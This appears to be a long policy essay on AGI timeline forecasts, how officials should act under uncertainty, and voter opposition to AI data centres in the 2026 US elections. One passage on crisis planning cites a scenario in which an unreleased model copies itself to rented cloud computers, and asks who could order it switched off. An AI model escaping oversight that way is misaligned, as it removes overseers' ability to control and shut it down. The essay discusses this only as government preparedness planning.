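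Estimates of the starting speed differ widely. METR found that programmers worked only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI, though it thinks the result is too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff put the figure at about 4 in a survey. Starting from 4 brings the date forward to September 2027, and starting from 1.04 pushes it back to spring 2030. These dates are only about two and a half years apart because the method assumes that the gain keeps doubling. If it doubled every ten months instead of five, starting from 1.04 would give early 2034. Much of the evidence for fast doubling comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff, one of which covered only heavy users of its coding tool. AI Futures itself suspects that the staff overestimate.

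Two other methods, one based on METR's task lengths and the other on company revenue, gave AI Futures similar dates, which Kokotajlo finds encouraging. But he and his colleagues guessed inputs for all three methods, and they concede that they may have unconsciously chosen numbers that fit their existing views. One of them, Brendan Halstead, thought the model was overconfident and lowered its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%.

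Since August, AI Futures has forecast what would happen if AI development went as fast as is technically feasible. This assumes that no regulation slows development, so an official considering such regulation can't treat the forecast as a prediction of what will happen.

Forecasts moved earlier again in November, after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz worries that some people are overreacting, but he still puts the chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 at not far below 50%. He also warns against plans that work only if the crucial events happen in 2027.

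A forecast is of little use if it doesn't define what it predicts. The *State of AI Report*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will grade that prediction when the report doesn't say what AGI is.

A new survey also supports the point that the AAAI survey, which asked about methods, provides little evidence about when AGI will arrive. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes a Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers. About 52% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, yet 66% said it already exists or will within five years, so at least 18% must have believed both. The poll was small and online, so the exact percentages don't mean much.

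### What the measurements show

METR measures the length of the tasks an AI system can complete by how long they would take a human expert. When the institute's survey opened in April, the record was 1.5 hours at an 80% success rate. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos at 3.1 hours.

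The same experts gave an even chance that a model would reach eight hours by 2030. Taking that long would be a sharp slowdown. According to the RAND report, task lengths have doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, the 80% record would go from 1.5 hours to eight in about 17 months, by September 2027. Starting from Mythos's score, it would take less than ten months. The experts may have foreseen an obstacle, but it seems more likely that they were too cautious.

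These lengths apply only to a particular kind of task and level of reliability. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed half the time on software jobs that would take a person years, provided the result was easy to check and the job needed few new ideas. At 90% reliability, the predicted length fell to hours or days, and work such as payroll needs to be much more reliable than that.

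The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. In August, AI Futures put the current score at 161 and its growth at 15 points a year. The points are hard to interpret on their own, but the leading AI company's revenue has so far grown about tenfold for every 15-point increase. Fist and colleagues found no recent speed-up in Epoch's figures, so the index is better evidence of fast, steady progress than of a sudden explosion.

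Ordinary workplaces have changed far less. Aigazine reports the institute's baseline estimate that 4.1% of American working hours involve AI, and the experts' forecast that 18% will by 2030. It also says the experts gave 23% odds to rapid progress by 2030, but they were estimating what share of the panel would say that a rapid scenario best matched events. The RAND report cites evidence that AI's overall effects on the labour market remain small. METR's study of programmers suggests that a model can do very well on a test and still save its user little time.

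These figures support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption is slow. They are weaker evidence about 2035, because offices can lag for years and then catch up. An AI company that automates its own research also doesn't have to wait for other companies to adopt AI.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

Doubters have done badly at predicting what AI could do. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, and its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares their forecasts with the results. Superforecasters had given AI a 9.3% chance of reaching the score it did on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, and a 7.2% chance on MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. Experts had given 21.4% and 25%. AI then reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which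 superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely and experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

More recent forecasts also tended to underestimate AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when an executive promised something in six months, the right estimate was six to 18 months.

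*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) gives the executives a worse record than Todd does. It counts only one of five settled predictions as a success, the one about olympiad gold. The failures include Geoffrey Hinton's claim that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site collects the most publicized predictions, so it would be unfair to judge less vocal believers by its 20% success rate.

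The two records fit together fairly well, since doubters mostly underestimated test results and several of the believers' worst misses were about workplaces. An earlier analysis of a Metaculus tournament, published by Open Philanthropy, showed a similar pattern. Forecasters had underestimated progress on AI tests and overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, the economic indicators that matter more to a treasury.

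AI Futures estimates that events have moved at about 70% to 90% of the pace in its own scenario, *AI 2027*. At 75% of that pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The scenario was less accurate about governments. In it, China had consolidated its AI projects and made computing power a priority by mid-2026, but AI Futures has seen no sign of this.

The Metaculus dates have moved in both directions, and too often for an official to rewrite her plans each time. The median for the weaker kind of AI was once January 2026, which has passed. By December 2024, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* had a median of December 2026, and the date is now September 2027. For the stronger kind, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of April 2030 in February 2025. Eight months later it was June 2033, according to the page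 for a related question by Anthony (2020), and it has since moved back to November 2030.

Nobody has a track record of predicting AGI itself, because forecasters don't agree that it has arrived. The RAND report notes that someone who forecasts next year's test scores well may still be bad at forecasting AGI. It also cites a study of 95 old AI predictions in which experts did no better than non-experts. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five kinds of expert and found that all had shortened their estimates, but none seemed especially reliable.

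A planner could reasonably start from the panel's estimate of a 35% chance by 2040 and treat it as more likely too low than too high, given how often such panels have underestimated AI. The evidence doesn't justify picking a specific year.

### The evidence dilemma, and a test case in California

Officials therefore have to choose between acting early on weak evidence, which may entrench a bad rule, and waiting for better evidence, which may come after the damage is done. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) reports that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma". Xavier also describes scenarios from the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, that run from a plateau in AI progress to an acceleration by 2030. The OECD thinks current evidence can't rule out any of them.

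Dean Ball faced the dilemma in 2024, when California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to make developers of the largest models guard against catastrophic harm. He suspected that models would soon create new biological and cyber dangers. But as he recalls in Hyperdimensional, he wasn't confident enough about when or how those dangers would appear to justify even light regulation, so he opposed the bill.

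He also said he would reconsider if a model learned what psychologists call "system 2" reasoning, which includes reflecting on a problem, catching mistakes and backtracking. Models were still poor at this. In September 2024, while the governor was still deciding whether to sign the bill, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem before answering. Ball tested it for a few weeks and decided it was the breakthrough he had described. A year later he supported SB 53, California's successor bill, which makes large developers publish their safety practices and report serious incidents.

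People in political arguments rarely name the evidence that would change their minds and then change their minds when it appears, as Ball did. Officials could do the same and lose only some pride. But SB 53 also required less of companies than SB 1047 did, so we can't tell how much of Ball's support for it came from o1 and how much from the lighter requirements.

His method was also slow. The evidence he was waiting for came in September 2024, and about a year later he was supporting a bill. The delay did no obvious harm, but a year would be a long time if Mowshowitz is roughly right about 2027.

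### Why waiting can lock things in too

Ball demands so much confidence because he worries about lock-in. Every law includes lawmakers' guesses about the future, which often turn out to be wrong in ways that nobody could easily have spotted at the time. His example is SB 1047, whose thresholds for computing power soon became outdated. He expects laws about AI to contain more of these mistakes than laws on most subjects, and concludes that legislators should be more cautious when legislating on AI.

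A reader commented on Ball's essay that caution also locks in a path. Officials who wait learn which policies are wise, but by then they may have lost the chance to pass them because legislators only want to punish someone. Ball's own prediction in the essay, that the politics of AI would become coarser and less connected to reality, supports this concern.

Leicht, in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, accepts part of each argument. He thinks it is too early to write detailed rules for superintelligence because we know almost nothing about the systems or the governments that will have to deal with them. We will know more after human-level AI arrives, but governments may then face mass unemployment among office workers, countries that fear falling behind militarily, and agencies that can't keep up, and some may choose terrible policies. He would therefore work now on softening job losses,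 sharing access to AI between countries, and getting people who understand it into government. His argument assumes a gap of some years between human-level AI and superintelligence, so it offers little to anyone who expects the gap to be a few months.

Legislators can act now and still reduce lock-in by giving a law an expiry date or letting a regulator update a threshold without a new statute. Neither fully solves the problem, because companies that have already hired compliance staff may lobby to renew a rule that keeps out competitors, and a regulator with the power to update a threshold can also set it badly. Still, Ball's argument is much stronger against a permanent, detailed statute than against a three-year reporting rule.

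### How likely is likely enough?

A small calculation shows how these arguments fit together. All its numbers are invented, and the unit could be billions of dollars.

Suppose an official can adopt a measure now or wait. Transformative AI has a probability p of coming, and it would cause a loss of L if nobody did anything. Acting now costs C, plus K if we expect the rule to be badly designed, and averts a share r of the loss. If she waits, she acts only once the technology is clearly coming, which costs C′ and averts a smaller share, s.

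Her expected cost if she acts now is C + K + p(1 − r)L. If she waits, it is pC′ + p(1 − s)L. Acting now is better when

p > (C + K) / (C′ + (r − s)L).

Let C and C′ both be 10, L be 1,000 and r be 0.30.

| Case | s | K | Acting now is better if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting works noticeably worse | 0.20 | 0 | About 9% |
| Waiting works almost as well | 0.29 | 0 | 50% |
| Waiting works noticeably worse, but the early rule is badly designed | 0.20 | 30 | About 36% |

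The panel's estimate of 35% by 2040 is well above the 9% threshold, just below the 36% one and below the 50% one. So an official who trusts the slower forecasters may still have good reason to act early on some measures. She would disagree with someone who expects AGI in 2028 only about measures with higher thresholds.

The size of the possible disaster matters less than people tend to assume. If waiting works as well as acting now, so that s equals r, the threshold is 100% however large L is. People who argue that the stakes are enormous have to show that early action would avert more of the harm than later action. Those who say a rule might be badly designed have to show that its cost is large compared with what an early start would save.

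The chance of a catastrophe belongs in L, the average loss if the technology comes, not in p. For example, a one-in-ten chance of losing 10,000 gives an L of 1,000. The same applies to a forecast that Harford (2026) reports in *The problem with P(doom)*, in which a group of AI forecasting systems gave less than a 5% chance that AI would kill around a billion people by 2050.

The calculation's most important assumption is that waiting reveals the danger in time. Suppose waiting averts 29% of the loss when the warning comes early enough, but there is a 30% chance of no useful warning. The average share averted then drops to about 20%, and the threshold falls from 50% to just under 10%. Ball and his critics could therefore reach opposite conclusions even if they disagreed only about the chance of a useful warning.

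The calculation also assumes that she never acts on a false alarm after waiting, and that losing 1,000 is 100 times as bad as losing 10. Anyone who fears extinction would reject the second assumption and accept a lower threshold. The calculation treats p as fixed too, so it doesn't suit bans or speed limits, which are meant to change whether and when the technology comes.

r and s are harder to estimate than p because they depend on what a policy would change. The RAND report similarly says that an official can't tell from a 20% forecast whether any action would change that probability. AI may eventually help with these estimates. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that AI systems now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. But about a year ago they did significantly worse on questions of the form "if we do this, what happens?", and the experts consulted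 for the post thought AI was still behind the best human forecasters on these.

### Preparing responses instead of ranking risks

An official who can't estimate these numbers can look for preparations that depend on them less. One approach is capability-based planning, which militaries and disaster agencies already use. Planners work out what a government would need to be able to do in many different emergencies, instead of trying to predict which emergency is most likely.

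*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses Britain's experience of COVID-19 to explain the appeal of capability-based planning. An influenza pandemic topped the country's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the government's preparations didn't anticipate spread by people without symptoms. The current national risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, which would exclude much of what people fear from AI.

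Their alternative starts with four kinds of danger: AI that escapes control, AI that helps someone seize power, AI used for biological attacks, and AI used for cyber attacks. For each, they collect eight scenarios that differ in specified ways, such as whether anyone intended the harm. For example, an unreleased model might copy itself to rented cloud computers. Planners can work out who would notice, which agency would be responsible, and whether that agency could legally order the cloud company to switch the machines off, even if they don't know how likely the escape is.

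The researchers then rate each government ability in each scenario. They ask whether it would apply, whether officials could use it in time without preparation, whether anything could replace it, how well it would work and what harm it might do. A government can use the ratings with whichever rule it prefers, such as favouring abilities that help often and rarely backfire, or insuring against only the worst cases.

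The researchers have so far rated 13 of 65 abilities, each at most twice, and did all the ratings themselves. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. But when the researchers counted only abilities that would decisively change the outcome, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed model qualified in 32%. Loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 of the 13 abilities, none of which had a substitute, so lacking even one could ruin the response.

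Those results are too weak to justify spending money, as the researchers more or less admit. The method also still relies partly on forecasting, because counting every scenario equally gives a far-fetched one the same weight as a plausible one, and the library contains more scenarios suited to fast AI progress than to slow. It is also designed for emergencies, so a minister could use it to decide who should switch off a runaway model, but not what should replace income tax if wages gradually disappear.

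### Radical Optionality

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock propose that governments build the capacity to regulate AI well without regulating it heavily yet. They assume that transformative AI is a real possibility within about ten years, that its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, and that it will eventually need some governance. They also assume that nobody yet knows how best to govern it, and that a capable institution takes a long time to build.

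They would require companies to report on their most advanced models, protect whistleblowers, and set up secure ways for allied governments to share information. They want governments to be able to test models before release and to write security standards that protect the files containing a trained model from theft. They would let regulators set the definitions rather than fix them in statute, which would have avoided SB 1047's outdated thresholds.

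This capacity raises s, the share of the loss that a government can avert by acting later. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that spending 1 now raises s from 0.20 to 0.29. That saves 90 if transformative AI comes, so the spending is worthwhile when the chance of transformative AI is above about 1%. The higher s also raises the threshold for the costly early rule from 9% to 50%. People who oppose early regulation therefore have the most reason to pay for inspectors and testing laboratories, because these make it safer to wait. On this view, Ball's combination of no-regrets measures and patience makes sense, but patience without the measures is much harder to defend.

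Winter and Bullock overstate how cheap and how obvious their proposal is. They say it would place only negligible burdens on companies, which is plausible for whistleblower protection but less so for the mandatory testing they also mention. And they are wrong to argue that if governments accept that transformative AI may come soon, virtually anything that even marginally improves the odds is worth its cost. With a 10% chance of transformative AI and the same L of 1,000, a measure that averts a thousandth of the loss is worth 0.1, so it would be foolish to spend 10 on it. The RAND report warns that reasoning like theirs can justify almost any amount of precautionary spending.

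Officials also need to know when to use this capacity. The RAND report suggests deciding in advance which events would make them reconsider, such as AI finishing weeks-long software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. The evidence required would depend on the policy. Security measures should respond to a model's demonstrated capabilities, even before anyone sells it. Help for workers can wait for actual job losses, as long as the government has already built the system to deliver it.

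Mengesha and colleagues point out that people may disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed, and that such disputes can stop governments from acting together. Ball could decide for himself that o1 had met his test, but a government would have to say in advance who decides, because the company that made the model will probably have its own view.

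## What public opposition asks of officials

Officials who act on a forecast still have to answer to voters, and American voters have turned sharply against AI. About a month before the November elections, nearly three-quarters of them told Quinnipiac University that they were more likely to back a candidate who supports stricter guardrails for AI, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). But "AI" in polls like this one can mean a data center, a chatbot, a company or a future machine, and people feel differently about each, so the results don't show that a legislator would lose votes for any work on transformative AI.

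### What people oppose

Data centres attract the most concrete opposition. In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults, 65% opposed building one in their community, including 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans. The researchers, whose article Talking Points Memo republished, also asked opponents to explain why in their own words. The environment came up in 28% of the answers, quality of life in 15% and utility costs in 10%. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry. Many of the others may distrust AI too, but they didn't mention it as a reason for opposing a data centre.

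The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* describes a similar result from a November 2025 survey. Americans judged data centres much as they judge other big industrial projects, above all by whether the projects would make their area a better or worse place to live.

Poll results on data centres depend heavily on how the question is worded. In May, Napolitan News Service (2026) told voters that data centres power the internet used for telehealth and streaming, and 49% favoured having one in their community while 40% opposed it. In October, CNBC asked about an AI data centre within 10 miles of home, and 63% were opposed and 13% in favour, according to UA.News' *63% of US voters oppose AI data centers near homes*. There were five months of campaigning between the two polls, so wording can't explain the whole difference. ARI's *National Tracking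 Poll* (2026), conducted for a group that favours AI regulation, offered a middle option, and 42% chose the view that data centres have benefits but should disclose their energy use and follow stronger rules, while 29% wanted communities to limit construction. Some people who tell pollsters they oppose a data centre would probably accept one on stricter terms.

People are more divided about AI products. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes an October poll in which 57% of Americans said AI was bad for society, but 50% said it was good for them personally. Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* reports a similar gap in April, when 56% of voters thought AI hurt job creation but only 30% thought it hurt their own lives. Someone can like using a chatbot to write her emails and still expect her nephew to lose his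 job because of AI.

Attitudes to the industry depend on which companies people have in mind. A December 2025 survey published by the advocacy group Climate Power (2026) found that 36% of Americans viewed OpenAI unfavourably and 29% favourably, while 79% hadn't heard enough about Anthropic to give an opinion. Google, which also builds some of the most advanced AI, had a 78% favourable rating, presumably because most people know it for search and maps.

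Pollsters have asked less often about superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which organised the Statement on Superintelligence, published a survey of 2,000 American adults. About 64% said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% wanted fast, unregulated development. However, the institute campaigns for a ban, and "until it is proven safe" is an easy condition to agree with. CNBC's poll gave people a reason to disagree, the risk of falling behind China, and 52% still wanted to pause advanced AI until Congress adopts safety rules, while 32% preferred to continue. This isn't a majority for a permanent ban on superintelligence, because the question was about a pause and "advanced AI" is a broader category.

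British opinion seems similar. In a YouGov poll for Miotti's group ControlAI in early 2025, 60% of British adults supported outlawing the development of AI smarter than humans. People in some other countries are much less worried. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries that year, half of Americans said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 16% of South Koreans. South Korean officials may find it harder to interest voters in the dangers of AI than to calm their fears.

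### Forty out of forty-one

On 3 November, voters approved 40 of 41 measures limiting data centre construction, according to the article in Talking Points Memo. Other counts differ, partly because some places were slow to report. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* counts 45 measures, and WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* cites a tally of 47. The industry's only victory was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters decided not to require public hearings before the town approves large industrial projects.

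Ohio has no statewide ban on data centre construction, although the article also refers to an "outright ban on data center construction in Ohio", which sounds like one. WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) lists the results of 21 measures in 18 communities, not counting recall votes. Eleven were local bans, eight of which apply only to data centres above a certain size, usually 25 megawatts. The other measures did things like reverse a rezoning or require a citywide vote on large developments.

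The campaign group Conserve Ohio wants to put a constitutional amendment on the state's 2027 ballot to prohibit data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts anywhere in Ohio. One of its organisers estimated in November that it had about 150,000 signatures, according to WVXU's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026). The group will probably need more than 459,000, because the requirement rises with turnout, which was unusually high this year.

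These votes don't represent the whole country. About half took place in one state, and people are most likely to organise a ballot measure where a proposed project has already made them angry. But the polls point in the same direction, and some of the votes removed officials from office. Piqua, Ohio, recalled three city commissioners, each with at least 70% of the vote, after they approved a data centre for Meta. Urbana recalled its mayor.

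### How much AI mattered in the election

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress on the same day, and news reports disagree about how much AI had to do with it. Much of the disagreement is because they differ in how they describe what looks like a single poll. Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026) carries the Associated Press's account of a survey of about 80,000 voters, which SSRS conducted for seven news organisations, including NBC, CBS, ABC and Fox. When several of these channels report that voters cared about data centres, their reports probably aren't independent evidence.

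News reports describe the exit poll question differently. Nazzaro and Frazin write in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23% of voters in NBC's exit poll called "data centers" crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor, for a total of 56%. Engadget describes the topic as "AI and data centers", while the Associated Press refers to "AI data centers". A voter who fears for her job but lives nowhere near a data centre might answer differently depending on the wording. The 56% is therefore poor evidence of how many people voted on AI itself.

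The larger problem is that voters could call as many issues "major" as they liked. CBS News (2026) reports that about nine in ten also called government corruption a major issue. When people have to choose between issues, AI ranks much lower, according to figures collected by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

| What people had to do | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether they would oppose a new data centre in their community | 76% would | Nazzaro and Frazin |
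| Rate its importance to their vote for Congress | 56% said "crucial" or "major" | Nazzaro and Frazin |
| Rank 11 issues (Gallup) | AI and data centres came 10th | Cato Institute |
| Name the issue that mattered most to their vote (*New York Times*/Siena) | Less than 1% named AI and data centres | Cato Institute |

Political scientists use the term "salience" for how high an issue ranks among the things voters think about unprompted. AI has low salience for most Americans, even though large majorities have an opinion about it.

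Cato concludes that AI was on voters' minds but did not define the election. The researchers behind the August survey think AI may have contributed to the Republicans' defeat. Among people who opposed data centres, 48% planned to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25% for the Republican. Democrats were more likely to oppose data centres, but the researchers still found a link between opposition and voting intention after controlling for partisanship, ideology and demographics.

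Their result is suggestive, but those controls don't obviously capture anger at President Trump or at prices, either of which could make someone hostile to both data centres and Republicans. The Pulse of NH's *ABC News Voter Polls explain how Democrats won the US House* explains the House result without mentioning AI. It reports that 43% of House voters wanted to express opposition to Trump, and that 96% of those voters voted for Democrats. Republicans who disliked data centres still mostly voted Republican, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

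Cato's reading is safer nationally, but the issue could have made a difference in a close race. Sherrod Brown called Jon Husted "the face of data centers" in Ohio's Senate race and beat him about 50% to 45%, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, said the state would stop issuing new permits for data centres, but he lost. His opponent said the pause was "in name only", and voters may not have believed Abbott, or they may have been voting about something else.

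### What the political money achieved

Politicians also have to consider donors. Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI this year. Leading the Future wants a single national framework for AI to replace state laws, and its donors include Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Public First wants stricter rules and has received money from Anthropic, which reportedly stipulated that its gift not be spent on elections. In many of the advertisements voters saw, one part of the AI industry was attacking another.

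HR NEWS (2026) summarises *The Intercept*'s analysis of spending records, which found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries and then largely stopped, putting only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against him, and Public First spent about $13.2 million for him. With 85% of the vote counted, he trailed Micah Lasher 35% to 39.1%.

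The industry could claim a victory, but Lasher also had the governor's endorsement and $10 million from a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg. Some observers thought the attacks had helped Bores by making him famous as an enemy of the AI industry. The result is equally awkward for Public First, which outspent its rival and still lost.

Heavy spending did little to help Republicans in November. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, report that Building the Future, a group closely linked to Leading the Future, spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, who lost in a state Trump had carried by 18 points. Elon Musk spent roughly $224 million on Republicans in Texas, where they lost nearly every statewide race. But Leading the Future and Public First each backed primary candidates who went on to win their seats, including Valerie Foushee,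 a North Carolina Democrat whom a Public First committee had supported with more than $1.6 million.

Graham's defeat suggests that an official who supports AI regulation has less to fear from the industry's money than she might have thought a year ago, at least while the industry is this unpopular. Brad Carson, who co-leads Public First, says the defeat shows that "being pro-data center can't help you", but one defeat in a Democratic landslide can't show that.

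### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists usually distinguish two views of what an official should do when she thinks her voters are wrong. A delegate follows their instructions, while a trustee uses her own judgement on their behalf. Edmund Burke gave the classic defence of the trustee in 1774, just after Bristol had elected him to Parliament. He told his voters that a representative owes them his judgement and "betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion". Burke then supported freer trade with Ireland, which many Bristol merchants opposed, and relief for Catholics. He withdrew from the 1780 election in Bristol because he was going to lose.

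Suppose a state senator represents Trenton, Ohio, where 80% of voters chose to ban data centres above 25 megawatts. She has to vote on a tax break for data centres elsewhere in the state, and on a $200,000 study of what Ohio would do if AI took over most office work.

If she is a delegate, she votes against the tax break, because her voters have made clear that they oppose data centres. They have given her no instructions about the study. The nearest thing to an instruction is a national poll from October, described in AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, and about as many wanted it to prioritise protecting workers. Both would be hard to do without thinking ahead, so she has some reason to support the study, though she might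 rank it well below the price of petrol, as her voters would.

Low salience also makes the study less risky than it looks. If less than 1% of voters choose a candidate mainly because of AI, very few will hear about the study, let alone punish or reward the official for it.

A trustee has more freedom. She can fund the study even if half the district thinks it is science fiction. She can also vote for the tax break if she believes her voters would be better off with the jobs. The commissioners in Piqua may have thought about Meta's project this way.

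Burke's case for treating an official as a trustee, free to act against her constituents' wishes, depends on her judgement, and an official who spends her week with lobbyists may mistake their views for her own. It also depends on the subject. People in Trenton know better than she does what it is like to live there and which bills they can't afford, but neither they nor she has special insight into when AI will automate office work. Burke's argument therefore gives her more freedom to fund a study than to overrule a town about a building next door. If she uses that freedom, she should be willing to lose her seat, as Burke was.

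In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), Hanna Pitkin argued that each view captures part of what it means to represent people. A representative who only carries out orders isn't really acting for anyone, and one who constantly defies her voters isn't representing them. Pitkin thought a representative should act in her voters' interests and be responsive to them. Voters' wishes and interests should normally coincide, and when they don't, the representative owes them an explanation in terms of their interests.

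This is the most useful of the three views for an official whose voters dislike AI, because it gives her an option besides obeying or ignoring them. If voters object to the study, she can explain that taxes on their wages help pay for the state's schools, and that someone should work out what would happen if those wages fell. Trump's warning that communities which refuse data centres will become "backwards and poor" also appeals to voters' interests, but it insults them, and few people are persuaded by insults. But if her voters hear the explanation and still think the money would be better spent on school buses, that is a reason to give the study a smaller budget.

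Most of the people who would write such a study are unelected civil servants. They are neither delegates nor trustees, and they can reasonably analyse an unpopular possibility as long as an elected official has authorised the work and decides what to do with the results.

### Foreseeing something is not endorsing it

Public opposition can be a strong reason not to build transformative AI without being a reason not to prepare for it. A treasury can study what would happen if machines did most desk jobs while the minister in charge tries to prevent it, just as a coastguard trains for oil spills without favouring them. The people most opposed to the technology arguably have the most reason to prepare, since they expect it to do the most harm if someone builds it anyway.

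Opponents of AI could object, sometimes rightly, that planning for a technology can help bring it about, unlike planning for a storm. If a state forecasts enormous demand for computing and builds power lines to meet it, data centres become easier to build. A minister who keeps saying that AGI is coming may persuade people that resisting it is pointless. Officials therefore shouldn't dismiss voters as confused when they suspect that a plan is really a way of helping AI companies.

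A rough test of whether a measure takes a side on AI is whether it would make the technology cheaper to build, easier to sell or harder to refuse. A memo on the tax base would do none of these, but a tax exemption for data centres would make AI cheaper to build, so an official who adopts one as preparation has taken a side on the question her voters care about. Government safety testing is harder to classify because it could keep a dangerous model off the market, but a pass might also reassure customers who would otherwise have avoided the model.

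### Which plans opposition helps, and which it hinders

Public opposition to AI helps officials most when they want to impose restrictions. Amy Acton, the Democrat who will be Ohio's next governor, campaigned on a conditional moratorium on new data centres, and Conserve Ohio complains that the conditions make it too weak. Senator Sanders, who wants to ban superintelligence, has cited the November results in calling for a national ban on data centres. Opposition should also help officials require safety testing and incident reports, because these requirements burden companies that few voters are eager to defend.

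Public opposition can also help with measures that hold companies to their promises. In the village of Perry, Ohio, 87% of voters backed an ordinance that requires data centre developers to post a bond behind their claims about jobs and tax revenue before they receive tax incentives. No other Ohio restriction won a larger share of the vote, and the ordinance didn't ban anything. A planner could use such bonds more widely, because they make a company bear some of the cost if its forecast is wrong.

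Popular restrictions on data centres may do little about transformative AI. Projects in Ohio that already have permits or are under construction will largely go ahead, and companies can build elsewhere. Cato mentions a $15 billion expansion by Google in Malaysia. A town that keeps out a data centre avoids the noise, but a model trained in another country could still do its residents' jobs. There is a risk that officials will pass a local ban, tell voters they have dealt with AI, and leave the tax base and the unemployment fund unchanged.

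Opposition makes it harder to adopt measures that assume transformative AI will arrive, especially those that involve using more AI. The fully verifiable data centre that Fist and colleagues recommend would help countries police an AI agreement, but like any other data centre, it would be illegal in Trenton if it drew more than 25 megawatts. Worries about privacy could also delay the proposal to give civil servants the best models. In Fox's April poll, 63% of voters said AI hurts privacy.

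Workers might welcome help from the government or resent it. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate around the clock. Someone in his position might want a law that keeps a human driver in the cab, and might take an offer of wage insurance as an admission that his job is already gone. An official can support both. The insurance costs the state little if the law holds. If the law fails, Theusch will need payments to start soon after his last trip, so someone has to set up the scheme while he is still driving.

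## Why people find the possibility hard to accept

Theusch can picture the machine that might replace him, because self-driving trucks already exist. Many officials find it harder to take seriously a machine that could do their own jobs. Writers have proposed at least five psychological obstacles: people misjudge exponential growth, have nothing to compare transformative AI with, associate it with films, fear it without having anything to do about it, and don't want to be the first to bring it up.

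Roser (2022) described versions of the first three reasons in *Artificial intelligence is transforming our world*, an essay for Our World in Data. Most of the evidence for all five comes from research on other subjects, such as pollution, floods and vaccination, so we have to guess how well it applies to AI.

### Misjudging exponential growth

Roser thinks people underestimate how quickly technology can change the world. For most of history, people grew old with the same technologies they had used as children, but people today get used to things they couldn't have imagined when they were young. Psychologists have studied a narrower error called exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate a quantity that keeps multiplying by the same factor.

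In a classic experiment published in 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed psychology students a pollution index for 1970 to 1974 and asked them to predict the 1979 value by intuition. The values were 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148. The index multiplies by about 2.7 each year, so the answer is about 22,000. Wagenaar and Sagaria reported that it wasn't unusual for two-thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value.

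In Wagenaar's model, which he and Han Timmers explain in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, people extrapolate exponential growth by multiplying, but by too small a factor. This is slightly different from the straight-line extrapolation that writers often describe. If the true factor is e^b, people behave as if it were αe^(βb), where α is about 1 and β is usually below 0.2. In the pollution example b is 1, so someone with a β of 0.2 would multiply by about 1.2 each year and predict roughly 400 for 1979. Showing people more of the series didn't help.

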